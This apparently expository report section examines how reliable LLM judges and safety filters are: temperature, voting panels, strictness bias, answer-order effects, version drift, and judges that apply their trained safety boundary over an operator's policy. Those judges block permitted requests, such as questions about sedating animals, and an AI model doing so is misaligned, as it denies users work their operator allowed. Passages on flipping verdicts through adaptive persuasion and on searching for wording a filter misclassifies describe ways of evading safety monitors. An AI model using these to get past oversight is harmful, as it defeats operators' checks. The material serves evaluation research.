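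Larger panels of models often fail to agree. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) had 17 open models rate suicide risk in 11,189 Chinese group conversations and accepted a label only if about two-thirds of the models agreed. The models reached that threshold on 63.9% of conversations. The study excluded the rest from training and evaluation, so accuracy measured on the accepted labels probably overstates how well a system would handle all the conversations.

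Averaging the scores of several models does not remove a bias they share. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, three models scored possible replies to suicidal people, with positive scores meaning that a reply was appropriate. Experts' scores averaged −0.20, while the models' scores averaged 0.67, 0.41 and 0.53. Two of the models reproduced their scores almost exactly when asked again, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Averaging all three models would give 0.54, which is still more favourable than the experts' average.

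### Labels from clinical reports

Temperature has very little effect when a model has a clear answer to copy, as it usually does when extracting a fact from a report. Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to extract information from 2,073 real Hungarian pathology reports. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched a database compiled by hand.

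| Temperature | Organ | Tissue type | Tumour stage | Tumour size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 95.8% | 87.6% | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| T = 0.2 | 96.1% | 88.3% | 95.5% | 79.5% |
| T = 1 | 95.7% | 88.3% | 95.6% | 78.9% |
| T = 2 | 95.2% | 87.9% | 95.2% | 77.4% |

By the temperature formula, an answer's probability of 0.99 at T = 1 would fall to 0.91 at T = 2. Accuracy barely changed, so the model probably gave most of its answers, including many of the wrong ones, a probability very close to 1. A setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens could have had a similar effect. Some mismatches were not really errors, because reports often gave several measurements of one tumour and the model sometimes named a more specific tissue type than the database did.

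Posta and colleagues also ran the system three times at T = 0.1 and found almost no change in accuracy. As in Rane's experiment, however, similar accuracy does not prove that individual answers stayed the same.

Very high temperatures make malformed output more common. In *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications* (Windisch et al., 2024), GPT-4o extracted the number of participants from published trials. About 99% of its answers had the right format up to T = 1.5, but only 89.2% did at T = 2. *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale* found that temperature had little effect on how well models judged eligibility for trials, though T = 0 was slightly better.

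Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* that less repeatable models can be more accurate. They asked twelve models ten yes-or-no questions about each of 100 real notes from a lung clinic, and repeated each question ten times. Seven models ran at T = 0 and gave nearly the same answers every time. The other five were reasoning models fixed at T = 1, and between 93% and 100% of their runs matched the majority answer, depending on the model and question.

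| | Temperature | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 95.5% | 95.7% | 90.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 95.5% | 95.0% | 91.3% |
| o1 | 1 | 97.3% | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.0% |

The two reasoning models in the table did better mainly because they missed fewer "yes" answers. Their advantage probably comes from reasoning rather than the higher temperature, though the study did not vary temperature within any model. The three physicians' individual answers matched their joint consensus 96.2% of the time. The variation between a reasoning model's runs was roughly as large as the differences between physicians, even though the physicians had helped set the consensus they were measured against.

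*Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up* (2025) used a panel to find radiology reports of unexpected growths that needed another examination. The panel combined two language models, each with two prompts, and two smaller classifiers trained for the task. The F1 score for cases needing follow-up rose by more than 0.10, and the panel did better overall than any member. Mixing the two kinds of system may have helped because they made different errors. For example, the smaller classifiers often misread standard guideline text that software had inserted into reports, while GPT read it correctly.

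F1 again does not show whether the gain came from fewer missed cases or fewer false alarms. The tie rule made missed cases more likely. If three systems labelled a report as needing follow-up and three labelled it as containing no such growth, the panel's output was the second label. Krishnan and colleagues instead resolved ties in favour of the more severe level, which is safer if a missed case does more harm than a false alarm.

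*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used nine models to read brain scan reports and check a tool that detects bleeding. The panel scored 0.571 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a single score where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-4o alone scored 0.522. Three of the models together scored 0.558, so the other six added little.

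### Repeated votes in diagnosis

The clearest medical evidence directly comparing a single verdict with a repeated vote comes from diagnosis, a related task with many possible answers. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* tested four models on 94 cases. Ten votes raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 46 correct diagnoses to 52. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 70 to 69 with ten votes, and to 68 with 15 or 20. GPT-5 and GPT-4o did not change significantly. Gemini with a single run was much more accurate than Claude with 20, so choosing a better model helped more than voting.

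Repeated runs can also identify which cases need a doctor. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* scored how closely a system's diagnostic outputs matched across runs and accepted only cases that scored above a threshold. With three runs, the system accepted 51.7% of cases and made seven errors among them. With ten, it accepted 46.3% and made one error, but more than half of the cases still went to a person.

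## Verdicts that are stable and wrong

A judge keeps its systematic biases even when a developer removes all random variation from its verdicts. It may be too strict, for example, or apply a different policy from the one in its instructions. Some of the best measurements of these biases come from marking students' work, where researchers can compare the judge's marks with human ones.

### Strictness that temperature does not change

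In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model marked every essay three times at T = 0.7. On average, Llama 3.3 70B gave 30 points more than the human mark and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 points fewer. The other ten models also averaged below the human marks, but by less than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

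Every model's marks correlated with the human marks to a similar degree, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores any constant difference between two sets of marks, so a developer who used it to choose a judge would not notice that two candidate judges were 219 points apart.

Sunkavalli repeated part of the marking at T = 0 with 11 of the models. This removed 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated marks, depending on the model. The average mark moved by at most 9 points in 1,000, so the strict models remained almost exactly as strict. A breakdown of the variation in all the marks shows that averaging more runs would not have changed their strictness either.

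| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between exam questions | 60% |
| Some models being stricter than others overall | 17% |
| Models disagreeing about particular essays or questions | 15% |
| Differences between repeated runs | 8% |

Even an unlimited number of runs would remove only the last 8%. The human marks came from essay-correction websites and contain errors, but these errors do not affect the gaps between models. On a set of English essays, two trained people's average marks differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' average marks spanned 15% to 33% of it, depending on the exam.

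Safety judges also differ in strictness, as Claude Haiku and Claude Opus did in the test by Latif and colleagues. The finding about temperature may apply less well to safety filters, because changing the temperature can change the overall strictness of a filter with two labels. If the filter gives many borderline messages a 0.4 probability of being unsafe, it flags about two-fifths of them at T = 1 and none at T = 0.

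### A stable ranking that does not match the human one

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* compared a model's agreement with itself to its agreement with human markers. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 60 scripts, each containing five short essays on the history and philosophy of physics, six times at T = 0. Individual marks varied between runs, but the order of the scripts was fairly stable, with a correlation between runs of 0.82 without the human markers' guidance and 0.85 with it. The correlations with the human ranking were only 0.15 and −0.03, respectively.

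This does not prove that the model's ranking was wrong, because the human markers hardly agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.05 between any two. The study compared the model with the mean of five markers, which is more reliable than a single marker but still very noisy. Even a judge that perfectly detected whatever the five markers' scores had in common would correlate with their mean at only about 0.4 or 0.5. The model may have consistently measured something the markers did not care about, or the essays may have been too similar in quality for anyone to rank.

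The same study shows how a judge can look accurate without telling good work from bad. The average mark from five models was typically 13.4 marks out of 100 away from the human mean. When the prompt included sample essays with their human marks, the difference fell to 3.2, less than the typical 6.8 between two human markers. Yet the correlation with the human ranking was still only 0.03. The models had apparently learned from the samples that most essays score in the mid-60s, and a judge that gave every essay 66 would also have had a small average error.

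A correlation near zero is unlikely for most safety verdicts, because people agree on clear cases of harm far more than these markers agreed on essays. Borderline items are more like the essays. The clinicians in the study by Holley and colleagues barely agreed on the journal entries they felt least sure about, and a model could give those entries the same rating every time and still be wrong.

### Details that should not matter

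A judge may also react to features of the input that have no bearing on the correct verdict, such as the order in which it sees two answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* had models compare every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, once in each order. It measured inconsistency as the share of pairs for which the model's preference changed when the order was reversed.

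The easy set contained answers from six models of very different ability, while all the answers in the hard set came from one model. For the small Qwen3 model, temperature made no real difference on either set, and inconsistency stayed near 0.13 on the easy set and 0.38 on the hard set. The judge was probably reacting to the order of the answers, and would do so on every run.

On the hard set's safety questions, inconsistency between verdicts in the two answer orders was 0.27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.29 for GPT-5's chat model and 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of those pairs may have contained equally good answers, in which case the judge should have called a tie. People were also inconsistent, on 15% of pairs in a sample of the easy set and 33% in a sample of the hard set. A different person judged each order, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people. A developer can cancel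 the effect of answer order by asking the judge for a verdict in each order and recording a tie when the two conflict.

Irrelevant text in the prompt can affect a filter's verdict, even when the filter reads only one message and there is no order to swap. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested this by adding a string of 64 random characters to the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it. Nine models judged mostly borderline items from six datasets, three of them about safety. Each model judged every item ten times with the same prompt and ten times with a new random string each time. The temperature was zero for models that accept the setting. The table gives the share of runs that differed from the model's original verdict.

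| Judge | Identical prompt | New random string each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 9.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 11.7% | 11.8% |
| Average of all nine | 4.9% | 6.8% |

Most of the variation in the last column would have occurred without the string, which added only about two percentage points on average. The published averages combine safety with other tasks, such as detecting text written by AI, so the effect on safety verdicts alone could be larger or smaller. Under greedy decoding, a developer can find some borderline items by adding different random strings and seeing which verdicts change.

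Style can affect verdicts much more than random characters do. *Safer or Luckier?* had 11 judges decide which of two answers was safer and found that apologetic language alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. Combining several models into a jury made the verdicts more robust, but even the best juries remained sensitive to apologetic language.

The physics study found a similar weakness with answers that only look right. On 13 of its 1,151 structured questions, all five models gave full marks to an answer that the human markers gave zero. These were short calculations with a wrong result in the correct units and a plausible format. One gave the mass of evaporated water as 2.76 kg instead of 2.59 kg. No vote among the five models could have caught these errors. Giving the models the correct solution reduced these cases from 13 to two, but it also made the models more rigid. The number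 of answers that all five gave zero but the human markers gave full marks rose from nine to 12.

Panels also did little to reduce the effect of answer order. On the hard set, a panel of three strong models had an inconsistency of 0.245, compared with 0.250 for its best member. A panel of three weaker models had 0.400, compared with 0.415. The weaker panel did somewhat better on the easy set, where it reduced inconsistency from 0.133 to 0.116. Small gains like these are to be expected, since different models tend to make the same mistakes. People trying to get past a filter can search for wording that it misclassifies, and if the filter's verdicts are perfectly stable, that wording will work every time.

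### When someone disputes the verdict

Stability over repeated runs is a poor guide to how a judge responds to an objection. *Jagged Judges* also tested whether judges changed their first verdict when follow-up messages challenged it, for up to ten turns. The table gives the share of yes-or-no verdicts that changed on the three safety datasets, averaged over the nine judges.

| Challenge | WildGuard | AEGIS | HH-RLHF |
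|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt, repeated | 28% | 33% | 19% |
| False claim that other reviewers disagree, repeated | 29% | 31% | 44% |
| Arguments that another model adapts to the conversation | 70% | 79% | 74% |

The last row counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded, so its figures are higher than they would be for a single persuader. Selecting borderline items also raised the figures in the first two rows. On an ordinary sample from WildGuard, those fell to 20% and 16%, while the figure for adaptive arguments stayed at 70%.

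Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable of the nine judges when nobody challenged it, changing only 2% of its verdicts when the prompt was repeated or altered in irrelevant ways. Under sustained pressure it changed 44%, the fourth-highest rate. A developer who had only repeated the same request would not have discovered this.

The researchers conclude that pressure usually makes verdicts worse, because 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted challenges moved away from the reference label. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since with two labels, a judge that is right on 60% of the items would produce a split in this range by changing verdicts at random. The figures do show that the judges were not using the challenges to find their mistakes. Most filters give one verdict and receive no reply, so the problem mainly affects systems that let a user, or a program acting for one, appeal to the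 same model.

### Judges that apply their own policy

An operator may define "unsafe" differently from the company that trained the model. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether judges follow such a definition. They gave 13 judges, three of them trained specifically for safety, human-labelled requests in five languages. They then changed only the safety definition in the prompt and counted how many verdicts changed. A new definition might, for example, declare sexual content acceptable, or treat even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe.

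The judges mostly kept applying the boundary they had learned in training. Some models may be more flexible, since Alloula and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some of the four judges adapted when the definition changed from strict to lenient.

Judges applied new facts more readily than new rules. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English prompts containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, which were probably missing from most of the judges' training data. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average, a gain of about 10%. Explanations written for other prompts did no noticeable harm. An operator can therefore probably get a judge to recognise a new word for a drug, but may find it harder to get the judge to apply a rule allowing questions about that drug.

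Suppose a veterinary service writes a policy for its chatbot that allows questions about sedating animals. If the filter applies a general safety standard instead of this policy, it will keep blocking the message about the neighbour's dog, along with similar messages from people asking about their own dogs. Lowering the temperature or repeating the vote will not help, and a panel may not help much either, because the problem was common among the judges tested. The service would notice the problem only by testing the filter on items where its own policy differs from the usual one. A standard safety test contains few such items, so a judge can do well on it without applying the policy in its prompt.

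### Policies that leave cases open

Sometimes the policy does not determine the correct verdict. A rule against "helping people harm animals" does not specify how a filter should classify a message that could come from someone who wants a quiet night or someone who wants to poison a dog. With greedy decoding, the filter will give the same verdict every time, so the operator may assume the question is settled even though nobody has considered whether the verdict is a good one. Mixed verdicts would at least have drawn attention to the gap in the policy, as they did for Larsen's copyright requests.

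*Jagged Judges* provides some evidence that verdicts are less stable on unclear cases. When falsely told that other reviewers disagreed, the judges changed their yes-or-no verdict on 37% of the WildGuard items that had divided the human labellers and on 27% of those the labellers had agreed on. Disagreement among the nine models (average rank correlation 0.59) also predicted which verdicts would change under pressure better than variation between one model's repeated runs did (0.42).

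When a policy is unclear, disagreement is no longer a reliable sign of error. The physics study ranked items by how much its models disagreed and calculated how much of the total marking error a person would remove by correcting the top of the list. For structured questions, which have one correct answer, the top 20% of items accounted for 59% of the error. For essays, choosing items by disagreement worked worse than choosing them at random. If an operator sends disputed messages to a reviewer without first deciding what the policy means, the reviewer may only add another opinion.

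More explicit criteria can make a judge more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* had a judge write down its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers. Inconsistency fell by 16%, more than with either of the study's panels. The judge chose the criteria itself, so the experiment shows only that a fixed standard helps consistency. The operator still has to check that the standard is the right one. For the dog message, the operator could write a rule that the chatbot should refuse to name any substance but may suggest talking to the neighbour. If the model follows it, the rule would settle the case for a stated reason.

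### When the model changes

A verdict that has been stable for months can change when the provider releases a new version of the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

| Change of model | Change in average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
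| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were too large to be due to chance. They followed no pattern that a developer could have predicted, since the Sonnet models first became more lenient and then much stricter. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups would have seen marks drop by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. A similar switch could make a filter with a fixed threshold block far more messages, or far fewer. All the models ran on Amazon's servers, so part of each change may come from the serving software rather than the model.

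Keeping the old version is only a temporary solution. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, after it had marked the Brazilian essays but before it could mark the English ones.

A small set of fixed items is enough to detect large changes. When both versions marked the same 20 essays, a standard statistical test detected each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Two-label verdicts carry less information than marks, so a filter generally needs more items. If an update reverses 5% of verdicts, the chance of seeing no change is 36% with a set of 20 items and less than 1% with a set of 100. An operator who can read the label's probability will need fewer items, because the probabilities may move even when the labels stay the same.

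### Correcting errors that repeat

A judge with consistent errors is still usually preferable to one with the same number of erratic errors, because a developer can trace a recurring mistake to a cause, such as an unfamiliar slang term, and check whether a new instruction has removed it. With an erratic judge, a single correct verdict after the change could be luck. Consistency does not make the average error rate easier to measure. If a judge is wrong on 10% of 500 randomly chosen labelled items, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, whether the mistakes are random or would recur on every run.

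Sunkavalli tested the simplest correction, which subtracts the average difference between a judge's marks and human marks. Across all the judges, the typical error fell from 191 points without correction to 167 with ten human-marked essays and 160 with 100, so most of the benefit came from the first ten. The remaining error came from differences that varied from essay to essay, which a constant adjustment cannot correct.

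The effect on decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite was so strict that, judged against the human marks, it wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After a correction based on 100 essays, the shares were 10% and 16%. The correction cut the total number of wrong decisions by more than half but made wrongful passes 16 times as common. The same treatment would make a strict safety filter raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful messages. An operator who considers missed cases much worse than false alarms should choose a threshold that limits missed cases instead of matching the average human label.

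Such a correction applies only to the model version and prompt the developer measured it on. The change from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 caused an apparent drop of 133 points, and marking 100 essays again to calculate a new correction usually brought the results back to within 13 points. Changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the model. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall mark per essay instead of five separate ones, some judges became stricter by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks and others became more lenient by up to 0.41. A developer who rewrites a filter's policy therefore needs to retest the filter on labelled items, including new ones for any changed rule.
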